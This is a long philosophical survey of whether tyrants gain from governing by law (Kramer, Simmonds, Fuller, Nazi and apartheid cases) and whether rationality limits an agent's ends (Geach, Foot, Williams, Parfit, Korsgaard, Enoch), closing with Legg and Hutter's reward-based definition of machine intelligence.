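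Simmonds, also at Cambridge, argued in reply that terror often serves a tyrant better than law does. When officials keep to published rules, opponents know exactly what they can safely do. They can find one another by any means the rules permit, and their visible activity makes the regime look weak. Simmonds therefore expects a tyrant to want party thugs as well as judges.

An imaginary case shows what divides them. Two dictators, Anton and Boris, publish the same list of offences. It includes strikes and leaflets but not wearing a white flower, which opponents of both men have begun to do. In each country the police catch sixty of every hundred people who commit a listed offence, and the courts imprison them. Anton punishes nobody else. Boris also has party gangs, who each year beat up thirty of every hundred people, chosen at random.

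Peña Freire reports that Kramer measures the incentive to obey by the gap between a rule-breaker's probability of punishment and an obedient person's. In Anton's country the gap is 60 percentage points. In Boris's, an obedient citizen has a 30 per cent chance of a beating. A rule-breaker's chance of avoiding both the police and the gangs is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 per cent, which leaves a 72 per cent chance of being punished or beaten. The gap has fallen to 42 points, so Boris has weakened the incentive to obey his own list, as Kramer said he would. In general, if the police catch a share p of offenders and the gangs attack a share r of everyone, the gap shrinks from p to p(1 − r).

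Simmonds (2004), in *Straightforwardly False*, complains that Kramer keeps overlooking that punishment for breaking the published rules comes on top of the random violence. A striker in Boris's country may be beaten and then imprisoned. Striking adds a 60 per cent chance of prison there, just as it does in Anton's country, so it raises the number of punishments a person can expect by 0.6 in both.

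Both calculations are correct, but which one predicts behaviour depends on whether a second punishment hurts as much as it would alone. A broken arm does not make a year in prison any easier to bear, so Simmonds has the better argument about beatings. In Kramer's best example, a former inmate of a Japanese camp recalled that random executions had moved the prisoners to rebel because they felt they had less to lose. A prisoner could be executed only once, so p(1 − r) was the right measure in that camp.

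Hamish Stewart (2006), in *Incentives and the Rule of Law*, raised two objections, which Peña Freire summarises. He argued that people weigh the burden of obeying as well as the risk of punishment, and that somebody with little to lose still loses something by disobeying. Kramer answered that he was measuring only the effect of the threatened punishment, and that people respond to such comparisons even when doing so is irrational. The reply is fair, but Stewart's point about the burden of obeying limits how much obedience Kramer can promise a tyrant. If Anton demands most of the harvest, hungry farmers may hide grain however reliably he punishes them.

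The example has so far assumed that Boris's gangs choose their victims at random, which Simmonds thought unlikely. Suppose instead that they beat up only people who wear white flowers. Anyone who leaves the flower at home is safe from them, so for that person the gap for listed offences returns to 60 points. Boris also deters a form of opposition that Anton's law allows. Anton could add white flowers to his list, but his opponents would soon switch to yellow ones. Simmonds points out in his notes that repeatedly amending the list would make Anton's laws unstable, and that banning "all signs of disloyalty" would make them unclear. Simmonds's case is strongest here, because a ruler can list only the forms of dissent he has already thought of.

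But Boris's method works only if his gangs know who is disloyal. If people denounce their neighbours to settle quarrels, the beatings become random again, and keeping quiet no longer protects anyone. Fear also makes people hide their opinions and feign enthusiasm. Simmonds counted this as an advantage for a tyrant, because opponents then cannot see how many they are. But Boris can't tell how many opponents he has either, whereas Anton can count the flowers.

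The dictators also differ in how much cooperation they can expect. If a ruler mainly wants silence, unpredictable violence may serve him well. Peña Freire mentions the disappearances under Latin American regimes, which spread fear and discouraged opposition. But if a ruler needs engineers to report cracks in a dam, they have to know they won't be beaten for it. His officials need the same assurance, since a stationmaster who fears punishment for any mistake will do nothing until he has orders.

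Kramer's reasons are therefore strongest where a ruler needs people to do complicated things, and Simmonds's are strongest where the ruler needs people not to oppose him. A clever tyrant would use Anton's methods for the railways and Boris's for politics. This may be enough for Kramer, who asks only whether wicked officials have reason to observe the rule of law "to a significant extent". Simmonds thought the claim becomes trivial if a modest amount of legality satisfies it. He also doubted that a regime which often attacks law-abiding citizens is a clear case of the rule of law.

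### Useful to a tyrant and still worth having

Kramer thought that if selfish reasons were enough to make a ruler govern by law, legality would be morally neutral. Simmonds argued that this reasoning led to the absurd conclusion that well-being is morally neutral too. A tyrant, he said, also has a selfish reason to cure diseases and reduce unemployment, because healthy and happy people have more to lose by going to prison. Kramer replied that people deciding whether to obey a law consider the punishment but not the diseases they might catch anyway.

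Kramer's reply does not address the main difficulty, which is that an act done for a selfish reason can still do good. A tyrant who drains a malarial swamp to get stronger soldiers still does the villagers good. Peña Freire gives a historical example from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argued that nineteenth-century elites in Britain and elsewhere extended the vote mainly to avoid revolution. Their motive does not make the vote worthless. So Kramer could be wrong about the value of legality even if he is right about the incentives behind people's decisions.

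Simmonds located that value in a kind of freedom. A slave with a kind and permissive master may do many things, but he is not free, because all of it depends on his master's will. People who live under rules depend on the rules instead. Kramer objected that somebody's will determines what the rules contain. Simmonds replied in a note that since rules must be prospective and reasonably stable, the law may at any time conflict with what the lawmaker now wants. This protection is real but sometimes small. A woman whom a published law bars from every profession no longer depends on each employer's whim, but she still can't work.

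Peña Freire proposes comparing law with the other methods a ruler might use. It is better to face a robber with a knife than one with an automatic weapon, even though robbers use both. On this approach, legality has some moral value under a wicked regime if the regime's subjects would be worse off without it. Whether they would be worse off is partly a historical question.

### The German evidence

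Fuller complained in 1964 that Hart had never named a regime that combined great wickedness with genuine respect for the principles of legality. Fuller's own 1958 article had described how the Nazis violated those principles. After Hitler had more than seventy members of his own party killed in the purge of 1934, his cabinet passed a law that declared the killings lawful after the fact but did not name the dead. Fuller also repeated a report that a secret enactment had authorised the mass killings in the concentration camps. He thought that even the possibility of secret instructions weakened published law, since nobody could be sure that officials were following it.

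Ernst Fraenkel, a labour lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938, had seen more of the regime's everyday law. In *The Dual State* (1941), he distinguished a "normative state", in which courts and officials applied the statutes, from a "prerogative state", in which the police and the party did as they liked. Businesses needed enforceable contracts and secure property, and mostly had them. But the political authorities decided for themselves which matters were political, so nobody's rights were safe once the Gestapo took an interest in a case. It could arrest a defendant again after a court had acquitted him.

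Combining Anton's and Boris's methods would produce very nearly this mixture. Kramer's reasons explain why the regime kept its contract law, and Simmonds's explain why it also wanted the Gestapo. Fraenkel described only what the Nazis did, and he finished his book before the worst of their crimes, so his account does not prove that the mixture was the best policy even for them.

Kristen Rundle (2009), in *The Impossibility of an Exterminatory Legality*, complains that legal philosophers use Nazi law to show that law is amoral but pay little attention to how Jews experienced it. She points out that law's role in Jewish life did not extend to the extermination programme. From 1933 the regime published laws that excluded Jews from the civil service and later forbade them to marry other Germans. These laws were cruel, but Jews could find out what they prohibited and arrange what was left of their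 lives around them. Rundle (2012), in *Law and daily life*, notes that historians tend to describe the pogrom of November 1938 as the end of "daily life" for Jews who had lived under these laws.

Nobody could have planned their life to avoid the extermination. Peña Freire observes that the resolutions of the Wannsee Conference, where officials planned it in 1942, violated virtually all of Fuller's principles. They were secret, contradicted published law, and used misleading terms. They also condemned people by racial classification, so victims could do nothing to comply. A clear statute could have told officials whom to kill, and they could have obeyed it, but it would still have given the victims no rule to follow.

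Rundle's contrast between the laws and the extermination is important, but published law helped to prepare the killing. A regulation of 1935 defined who was a Jew by counting grandparents, so officials knew whom to look for. In November 1941 another regulation stripped Jews living abroad of their citizenship and property, and the regime applied it to people it was deporting. Judges remained on the bench throughout, and statutes continued to appear in the official gazette.

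Peña Freire treats Wannsee and Stalin's long rule as evidence against Kramer, because they show that a regime can coordinate enormous crimes without governing by law. He quotes Stalin's remark of 1937 that only bureaucrats think planning ends when the plan is made. Stalin wanted to remain free to reward loyalty and punish disloyalty as he went along. The examples refute the claim that large-scale evil requires legality. They are weaker evidence against Kramer's claim that legality would have been useful, since Stalin might have achieved more of his aims with a more predictable government. The officials who organised the deportations needed timetables and consistent instructions, but they did not need the victims to know the instructions, and deceiving the victims made the work easier. Fuller called this kind of coordination managerial direction, and it requires clarity among officials but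 not publicity.

### Two readings of Fuller

In *Forms Liberate* (2012), Rundle uses Fuller's published and unpublished writings to argue that his main interest was the connection between the form of law and human agency. A ruler who governs by general, public and followable rules has to treat his subjects as people who can act for themselves. On her reading, the principles of legality matter morally because of what they do for the subject, even if the ruler's motives are selfish. Fuller's position then does not depend on whether tyrants benefit from legality.

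Bennett (2013), in *Leaving the Hart-Fuller Debate and Reclaiming Fuller*, praises the book but disputes its account of how Hart's questions came to obscure Fuller's project. Bennett argues that Hart was reluctant to make much of his differences with Fuller and arguably never denied that legality has moral value. If Fuller spent years trying to prove to Hart that the principles of legality were moral, he was in "a strait-jacket of his own making". Bennett calls this a minor criticism, but if he is right, Hart could consistently have said that published rules are useful to tyrants and also better for their subjects. Hart's comparison with poisoning counts against Bennett's reading, since nobody thinks a victim gains anything from the principles of good poisoning.

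Jeremy Waldron emphasises the procedures that go with rules. In a passage that Peña Freire quotes, he writes that law channels power through forms and institutions even when this makes power harder to exercise, and that a government must sometimes accept defeat. This excites him about rule by law, a phrase that writers usually reserve for governments that use law merely as a tool. For Waldron, then, even such a government may lose a case. Nazi courts issued decisions that the regime disliked, but the Gestapo did not have to accept them, so South Africa under apartheid is a better test of Waldron's claim.

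### Courts under apartheid

The South African government built apartheid largely out of statutes that it debated in Parliament and published. The courts were fairly independent, and lawyers could argue against the government in them. David Dyzenhaus, a South African legal philosopher, examined the courts' decisions in *Hard Cases in Wicked Legal Systems* (1991). He found that some judges simply asked what Parliament had wanted and gave effect to it. Others presumed that Parliament had meant to respect older common-law principles, such as equal treatment and access to the courts, and interpreted the statutes accordingly. In Bennett's summary of this work, lawyers and judges should have used these principles of legality to resist apartheid, and sometimes did.

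In 1986 the highest court upheld an order releasing a man whom the police had detained under a security law. The law let an officer detain someone if the officer had "reason to believe" certain things about that person, and it barred courts from ruling on the validity of the detention. The judges held that the officer must actually have reasons and that the police had to show them. Waldron has this kind of government defeat in mind. The man went free because the government obeyed the court.

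But the following year the same court upheld emergency regulations that let the police hold people without a hearing and keep them from seeing a lawyer. The government also had an equivalent of Boris's gangs, a secret police unit based at a farm called Vlakplaas, which murdered opponents whom the state could have prosecuted or detained under its very broad security laws. Even a government unusually concerned with legal form evidently found advantages in violence outside the law.

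In both countries, when the regime wanted to kill people, it generally did so in secret and outside its published rules. This may show only that rulers choose methods to suit their aims. To support Fuller's belief that lawfulness improves those aims, we would need cases in which rulers first became more lawful and then, for that reason, less cruel. German judges went on applying contract law carefully for twelve years without any visible effect on what Hitler wanted. But two regimes can't settle the question, because a weak tendency might appear only across many governments, and because philosophers chose these two for their wickedness.

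South Africa provides a fairly direct test of Fuller's idea that rulers hesitate to write injustice into law. In 1953 the highest court upheld the acquittal of a black man who had entered a railway waiting room reserved for whites. The judges reasoned that Parliament had not authorised the railways to provide separate facilities that were substantially unequal, and that if it wanted inequality, it would have to say so in a statute. Within months Parliament passed the Reservation of Separate Amenities Act, which provided that separate facilities need not be equal.

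## Whether rationality itself limits what an agent can aim at: moral philosophy since the 1950s

The South African Parliament used ordinary instrumental rationality to serve an injustice when it passed legislation to get around the waiting-room judgment. Hart had expected many philosophers to refuse to call such conduct truly rational. Moral philosophers have argued ever since about whether that refusal is right, mostly without mentioning law.

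The argument depends on the difference between an immoral end and an irrational one. An end is immoral if it is wrong to pursue it, and irrational if merely having it is a failure of reason, even for someone who makes no mistake about facts or means. A man whose final goal is to get frostbite in all ten toes may be irrational, but he wrongs nobody. A proof that some ends are irrational would therefore need a further step to show that immoral ends are irrational, and philosophers have supplied that step in different ways.

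### Good burglars

Geach (1956) began *Good and Evil* by distinguishing predicative adjectives, such as "red", from attributive ones, such as "good". If I can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together we know that it is a red car. We can't find out that it is a good car this way, because nobody knows what would make it good until he knows that it is a car. "Big" is also attributive, so a big flea is not a big animal. Likewise, a good burglar need not be a good man.

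Geach opposed a group of Oxford philosophers who held that to call something good is mainly to commend it. He replied that he would certainly not be commending a man by calling him a good cut-throat. A commando leader might use the description to pick men for a special job, but such occasions are too rare to explain what the words mean. Someone who understands cricket but cares nothing for it can say which wickets are good for batting. This supports the view that purposive intelligence can be judged apart from the moral quality of its ends, because the noun after "good" sets the standard, and a speaker can call someone a good burglar without wanting what the burglar wants.

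Geach thought that the noun phrase "human act" supplies a standard, just as "burglar" does. A good chess move may be a bad human act, for instance if the player ought to be rescuing somebody. The poisoner's choice of dose could likewise be a good choice of dose but a bad human act. Geach then asked why a man who is planning adultery should care that adultery is a bad human act. He thought this was a fair question, and that the only relevant answer would appeal to something the man wants. His solution was that people can avoid choosing knives or horses but cannot avoid choosing how to act, so calling a way of acting bad should matter to everyone, whatever their particular desires.

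Here Geach moves from calling an act immoral to calling it irrational. If everybody necessarily wants to act well, the adulterer defeats an aim of his own. But choosing a thing is different from wanting a good one of its kind. Someone who chooses a knife to prop a window open doesn't care whether it is sharp. The poisoner can't help performing human acts, but he may care only about their effect on his brother. Geach relies on Aristotle for the claim that everyone aims to act well, and he admits at the end that he does not "see clear" about how desire is related to good.

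### The murderer's nerve

Courage is a harder case than burglary, because calling someone courageous is usually moral praise, yet murderers sometimes seem to have courage. Philippa Foot, another Oxford philosopher, discussed such a murderer in her essay "Virtues and Vices" (1978). People who would readily say that his crime "took courage" were reluctant to call it an act of courage. Foot explained this by comparing courage to arsenic, which is a poison but does not act as one everywhere it is found. Similarly, courage is a virtue, but it does not act as one when a murderer turns it to bad ends.

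Foot does not deny that the man has nerve, and she says he is free of the further defect of cowardice. So we can judge his nerve separately from his aim, as Aristotle judged cleverness, but whether it counts as a virtue on this occasion depends on what he does with it. The comparison with arsenic also assumes that courage usually serves good ends, because we class arsenic as a poison for what it usually does to people who swallow it. If courage helped murderers as often as it helped lifeboat crews, it would be hard to say that its characteristic operation was good.

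Annas (2023) raises the corresponding problem about intelligence. She starts from an Aristotelian account on which people acquire a virtue much as they acquire a skill, through selective and intelligent practice guided by others who already have it. She asks how well this comparison fits vice, and how to understand "the intelligence often shown by the vicious". A swindler may also have learned intelligently, by practising small frauds under an older swindler's guidance. If so, intelligent training cannot be what makes a virtue good, and we have to look at what the training is for.

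Foot changed her mind about whether the wicked are irrational. According to Voorhoeve, she first argued that everyone has reason to cultivate courage, temperance and wisdom, because these virtues are useful whatever one wants. She later thought that a person could recognise a moral requirement, as he might recognise a rule of etiquette, and have no reason to follow it. In a 1972 article she wrote that someone who rejects morality on these grounds can be convicted "of villainy but not of inconsistency".

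By the time of *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot had given up that view. She now argued that human beings depend on justice and kindness as wolves depend on hunting in packs. A person who ignores the claims of others is defective as a human being, just as a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective as a wolf. Foot held that the defect lies in the person's practical reason, because reasoning well about what to do includes recognising those claims. She drew on the American philosopher Warren Quinn, who had asked why it would matter so much whether we were rational if rationality could serve despicable ends as well as decent ones.

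This is a good question if "rational" is our highest word of approval for conduct. But we can answer that instrumental rationality matters as eyesight does, because we can do so little without it, yet is not the most important thing about a person. The wolf example has a similar gap. The idle wolf may be a bad member of the pack and also the best-fed animal in it. If wolves reasoned, Foot would have to show that a wolf's reasons come from what wolves in general need, not from what this wolf wants, before she could conclude that it had reasoned badly.

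### Reasons that start from what the agent wants

Bernard Williams argued that an agent's reasons can come only from the agent's own motives. Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. His false belief explains why he mixes the petrol with tonic and makes his conduct rational, but he has no reason to drink the mixture. On this account, a person has a reason to do something only if he could come to want to do it by deliberating soundly from his existing motives, with his factual mistakes corrected.

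Williams counts much more as deliberation than finding the means to an end. A person may work out how to fit two aims together by pursuing them at different times, or decide what would make an evening entertaining. He may also imagine an outcome so vividly that he stops wanting it. A poisoner who pictured the sickroom in detail, for example, might no longer want his brother to die. The motives Williams describes need not be selfish, since they include loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects.

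Suppose the poisoner gets his facts right, imagines everything, and still wants his brother dead. Williams discusses a similar case, Henry James's character Owen Wingrave, whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family claim that there is a reason for him to enlist even if nothing he cares about could lead him to it. Williams calls this an external reason. He argues that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and that the family tradition could explain Owen's enlisting only if he came to believe it was a reason. If he came to believe this by sound deliberation from his existing motives, the reason was already internal. If he came to believe it in some other way, perhaps because his family's speeches moved him, he did not reach the belief by reasoning.

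Williams concludes that it may be sensible to tell a man he is cruel, selfish or inconsiderate, but that it is "bluff" to add that he is irrational when nothing in his motives supports the charge. He says the same of the egoist, whose trouble "is not characteristically irrationality". We can still condemn the poisoner in the strongest moral terms. Williams just doesn't think that condemning a man as cruel becomes more serious if we also accuse him of poor reasoning.

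The weak point in Williams's account is its idea of sound deliberation. Korsgaard objected in 1986 that if some moral principle moved every rational person, it would already be among everyone's motives, and Williams's account would not rule it out. His argument doesn't show that there is no such principle. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* considers a related objection that uses Williams's own notion of a rationally sound route of deliberation against him. Williams corrects the petrol drinker's belief without asking whether the man cares about truth, so he would need to explain why the poisoner's callousness should not be corrected in the same way.

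Williams later answered that anyone who deliberates has an interest in getting the facts right, but that we cannot assume they have a similar interest in morality. This is persuasive, because the poisoner's plan will fail if he doesn't know how strong his powder is, but he can carry it out without being kind.

### A coherent Caligula

The poisoner has one hatred and is otherwise presumably much like other people. Philosophers have imagined somebody worse to test whether reason excludes any end. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard, who discussed Korsgaard's lectures in *Morality as consistency in living* (1999), is usually credited with the example of an ideally coherent Caligula, whose sole aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula has no false beliefs relevant to his aim, never mistakes the means to it, and has no conflicting values.

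Whether a coherent Caligula is possible depends partly on what "coherent" means. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) proposes that a person's attitudes are coherent, roughly, if it is logically possible for the world to satisfy them all together. Alex Worsnip, in *Fitting Things Together* (2021), uses a psychological test instead. Attitudes are incoherent if, by their nature, someone who clearly saw that he had them all would tend to give one up. Caligula seems to pass on either account, since the world could contain all the suffering he wants, and he can see his aim clearly without feeling any pressure to drop it.

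The historical Caligula was less consistent, since he is said to have doted on a horse. If he wanted every living creature to suffer and this horse to be comfortable, he could not have both. He could become coherent by extending his affection to everyone else, but also by tormenting the horse, which would require a much smaller change.

Sharon Street, an American philosopher, accepts Caligula as a real possibility in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She holds that a person's reasons follow from his own values together with the facts, and that no particular value follows merely from valuing things. Walden describes this as her main difference from Kantians such as Korsgaard, who think that practical reasoning itself commits us to moral principles. Street therefore accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. But our reasons also depend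 on our values, so we might have excellent reason to lock him up.

She argues that this conclusion is easier to accept if we imagine such a creature fully. When we hear the name Caligula, we picture a man who wants company, fears death and was once a child, and we suspect that he must care about somebody. A being with none of these traits would be stranger than any human tyrant. The example therefore answers whether such an agent is possible, but we can learn little from it about human beings. If nearly everyone has some sympathy, reflection might still improve most people, as Fuller's affinity claim suggests, though Caligula and his horse show why we can't take this for granted.

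Moral realists, who hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, agree that Caligula could exist but reply that he is wrong about what is worth doing. His values can be coherent and still mistaken, just as a conspiracy theory can be coherent and still false. Street has answered that if values were independent of everyone's attitudes, we would need extraordinary luck to see them correctly, because so many other coherent outlooks are possible. But this answer depends on treating all those outlooks as equally likely to be true at the outset, and a realist who thinks it obvious that agony is bad has no reason to grant that.

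Even if the realist wins this exchange, he has shown only that Caligula is mistaken. A doctor who prescribes the wrong drug because the laboratory mixed up the samples is mistaken but not irrational. To show that Caligula is irrational, the realist must add that Caligula has everything he needs to see that agony is bad, and that failing to see it is a fault in his reasoning. The first claim is plausible, since Caligula knows a great deal about agony, but Williams and Street deny the second.

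### Agony on a Tuesday

Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, tried to show that a person can reason perfectly from his desires and still be irrational because of what he desires. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he describes a man who cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But on every other day he would rather face agony on the next Tuesday than a slight ache on the Wednesday. Parfit says the man's indifference "is a bare fact", since he has no superstition about Tuesdays and does not think that the pain will hurt less.

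A man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could still be a very competent planner. He might book an operation without anaesthetic for Tuesday morning to avoid a sore arm on Monday, then arrive on time with the right documents. We can see that he has planned perfectly and still feel that something has gone badly wrong. Parfit thought the fault lay in the preference itself, because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

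Richard Chappell discussed Street's defence of this man in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). As he reports, Street pointed out that if the man's preferences change at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in effect in conflict, since the Monday self schemes to make the Tuesday self suffer and the Tuesday self regrets it. On that reading, this conflict may be all that disturbs us. If he instead stays indifferent throughout Tuesday, the conflict disappears, but it is then doubtful whether he is in agony at all, since agony seems to involve minding.

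Chappell thought there was room for a third interpretation. We might, for instance, imagine a man who hates the pain of his Tuesday surgery as much as anyone would but still thinks he was right to choose that day. If we still think he is irrational, a conflict between his earlier and later selves can't explain why, and Parfit's explanation becomes more attractive. In *Responses* (2017), a set of replies to critics, Parfit holds that reasons to avoid agony come from what agony is like and do not depend on anyone's desires. Street would say that we are judging the man by our own attitude to Tuesdays. I doubt that more details about him could settle the disagreement, because each side can describe them in its own terms.

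The man harms only himself, so his end may be irrational but is not obviously immoral. Parfit's next example comes closer to morality: someone who cares about other people's suffering only if they are within a mile of him. If a date is an arbitrary place to stop caring, a mile seems just as arbitrary, and a critic might say the same of the line between oneself and everybody else.

Parfit did not go that far. He came to think that we often have enough reason to put our own interests first, even when another act would do more good overall. That seems sensible, because whether a pain is mine matters more than whether it falls on a Tuesday. The poisoner also differs from the man with the mile. The poisoner singles out his brother because of their shared history, and hatred based on such a history may be wicked without being arbitrary. Parfit's argument applies best to Caligula, who responds to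 the same feature of agony that Parfit thinks gives everyone a reason to prevent it, but treats it as a reason to cause more.

### Korsgaard's unified agent

Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher, tries to show that anyone who acts at all has already accepted principles that lead to morality. She does not rely on facts about what is good in itself. She began this project in *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), two lectures at Cambridge, and developed it in a 1997 essay on instrumental reason and in *Self-Constitution* (2009).

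1. Instrumental rationality requires a person who wills an end to take the necessary means. This can only be a requirement if people are able to violate it.
2. Willing an end therefore can't just be wanting it most, or pursuing it in fact. If it were, anyone who neglected the means would thereby show that he had not willed the end, and nobody could ever violate the requirement.
3. So to will an end is to commit oneself to it as something one has reason to pursue. The instrumental principle binds only someone who has a reason for the end.
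4. A desire does not provide that reason by itself, because a human being can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. He needs a principle to answer the question.
5. The answer has to come from the person as a whole. If his strongest desire merely pushes him into motion, something has happened in him but he hasn't acted.
6. If he followed each desire as it came, with no principle that reached beyond the present case, nothing would distinguish him from a heap of desires.
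7. A unified agent must therefore act on universal principles, meaning principles that he is prepared to apply in every relevantly similar case.

The second step fills the gap Hume's account left about means. The third is more doubtful, because "has a reason" might mean that there really is a reason or only that the agent thinks there is. The poisoner thinks he has an excellent reason to kill his brother. If that is enough, the principle binds him whatever his end is. If there must really be a reason, and there is none for killing his brother, the principle does not bind him at all. In that case, we also could not say that his clumsy neighbour, who planned a murder but forgot to buy the poison, had violated it.

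John Broome has suggested a way to avoid this choice. On his view, the instrumental principle forbids the combination of intending an end and not intending the means one believes necessary. The neighbour can comply by going out to buy poison or by giving up the murder, and the principle doesn't favour either. We can therefore criticise his planning without supposing that there is any reason for the killing. Korsgaard can object that someone who drops each end as soon as it becomes tiresome would always comply and would never really will anything. But this shows only that an agent needs some persistence, and people can persist in immoral ends.

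Steps 5 and 6 revive Plato's claim that injustice sets a person at odds with himself, a connection Korsgaard makes explicit. Graves (2020), in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self*, finds a similar idea in both Korsgaard and the American philosopher Robert Brandom, that each of us is responsible for integrating himself by giving up incompatible commitments. This describes much ordinary reflection fairly well, but a person can also become more unified by giving up what is good in him. If a loan shark finds that pity keeps interfering with his collections, he can resolve the conflict by getting rid of the pity, and the demand for unity does not require him to close the business instead.

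The universality in step 7 does not exclude him either. "Whenever a borrower falls behind, I shall frighten his family" applies to every similar case and could guide a whole career. Korsgaard knew this, and she distinguished the requirement to act on some universal principle from the moral law, which requires principles that all rational beings could share. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen pressed the point in his published comments on her lectures. He described an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, feels real obligations under it, and despises himself when he fails to meet them.

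Korsgaard replied that the Mafioso's obligations are real but that he has a deeper obligation to give up the role. If he kept asking why being a Mafioso should give him any reasons, he would find that he had to value himself simply as a being who needs reasons to live by. Consistency would then require him to value the same thing in other people, including the ones he extorts. Her argument moves from irrationality to immorality at this point, after the seven steps are complete.

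But the Mafioso could say that he values his own humanity because it is his. Julia Markovits answers this in *Moral Reason* (2014), starting from a view close to Williams's, that reasons depend on what an agent values after rational deliberation. She asks why a man's valuing something should give him reasons at all. If the explanation is that he matters, then other people matter for the same reason. If he says that only his own valuing counts, and only for him, he has explained nothing. The argument has some force against a reflective Mafioso who thinks he is important. But Caligula might never have thought that about himself. He may want people to suffer without believing that his wanting it makes it worthwhile, in which case he has nothing to explain.

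Korsgaard also argued that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public. If a man torments a stranger and the stranger cries out for him to stop, the tormentor understands that the stranger is giving him a reason, not just making a noise. But understanding someone's reason is different from taking it as one's own. A chess player understands why his opponent wants to save the queen, and uses that knowledge to capture it. Caligula likewise has to understand his victims' pleas, because he learns from them that he is succeeding.

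Even if the argument worked, it could be unclear which morality would follow. In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) admires Korsgaard's account of why morality is rationally necessary but disputes her reason for rejecting theories that judge acts by their results. Two readers could accept every step of that account and still disagree about whether to kill one person to save five. Each might then regard the other's considered aim as contrary to reason.

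### Agents and shmagents

The Israeli philosopher David Enoch attacked the whole strategy in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Suppose Korsgaard is right that nobody counts as an agent unless he aims to unify himself under universal principles. Enoch imagines someone who replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", meaning someone very like an agent who lacks the aim of constituting himself as a unified one. He still moves about, gets what he wants and avoids what he dislikes. To show that he is making a mistake, Korsgaard needs to give him a reason to be an agent, and she can't get it from the definition of agency.

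Games are a useful comparison. Perhaps nobody is really playing chess unless he is trying to checkmate his opponent. If so, a chess player who ignores an easy mate is playing badly, but someone sitting at the board may still have no reason to care. He may enjoy making patterns with the pieces, and if we tell him that this isn't chess, he can agree and carry on.

Korsgaard's defenders reply that we cannot quit agency the way we can quit a game of chess. Korsgaard herself begins *Self-Constitution* by observing that human beings are "condemned to choice and action". Luca Ferrero developed this reply in 2009, arguing that someone who asks whether to be an agent is already weighing reasons and making up his mind, and so is exercising the capacity he claims to question. On this view, nobody could sincerely raise the shmagent's challenge.

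Enoch answered in 2011 that being unable to leave a game doesn't give a person a reason to play it well. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day may have no reason to care about winning. Enoch also argued that a challenge can be good no matter who raises it. We can ask whether the rules of agency have any authority without supposing that a real shmagent exists. In the same way, we can examine a sceptic's argument that nobody knows anything, even though a sceptic who claimed to know his own premises would contradict himself.

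Matthew Silverstein offered a different reply in 2015. If the shmagent is asking for a reason to be an agent, then on Korsgaard's view only the standards of agency could determine what counts as one. If he is not asking for a reason, it is unclear what he is asking. This reply works well against someone who demands a reason but refuses in advance to accept any standard for reasons. It is less effective against a critic who, like Parfit, thinks some reasons do not depend on agency, because that critic can say exactly what kind of reason is missing.

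The inescapability reply seems to me strong enough to protect the modest requirements. Nobody can plan anything without some regard for means and some consistency from one day to the next, so it makes little sense to ask to be exempt from them. But the poisoner wants no exemption and would never call himself a shmagent. He measures his powders carefully, keeps to his plan when he would rather do something else, and acts on a principle that he would apply to any brother who wronged him. Even if Korsgaard won the whole argument with Enoch, she would still have to persuade the poisoner that his victim's reasons are also reasons for him.

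## The orthogonality thesis and its critics, 2007 to 2026

Korsgaard's argument could persuade only an agent who gives reasons for what he does. Computer scientists wanted a definition of intelligence that would also cover machines that no argument could persuade. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one that leaves out morality. In 2012, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar idea of intelligence to argue that an extremely intelligent machine could have almost any goal.

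### Adding up rewards

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that many connect it with success. Robert Sternberg, for example, defined it as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, which for some people is good grades and for others is playing basketball well. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

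To turn their definition of intelligence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter needed a way to give an agent a goal. They used rewards, as people do when training dogs, which can't have a goal explained to them. After each action, the environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if he is right. With fair coins he should always guess one head, but if he notices that they are biased, he might do better to change his guess.

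Their measure adds up an agent's success in all possible environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any such history.
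- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, which is 1/1,024 at 10 bits and about one in a million at 20 bits. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because they thought an intelligent agent prefers the simplest explanation that fits the evidence (Occam's razor). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on decision making in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.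 Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness therefore looked for a practical substitute in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

The formula contains no moral term because the goal enters only through the rewards, and Legg and Hutter placed no restriction on what earns one. Suppose one environment gives a reward when a simulated patient recovers and another gives a reward when he dies. If the programs that define the two environments are equally long, success in either adds the same amount to the agent's score. An agent that could earn the reward for the patient's death but declined to would score lower than one that earned it.

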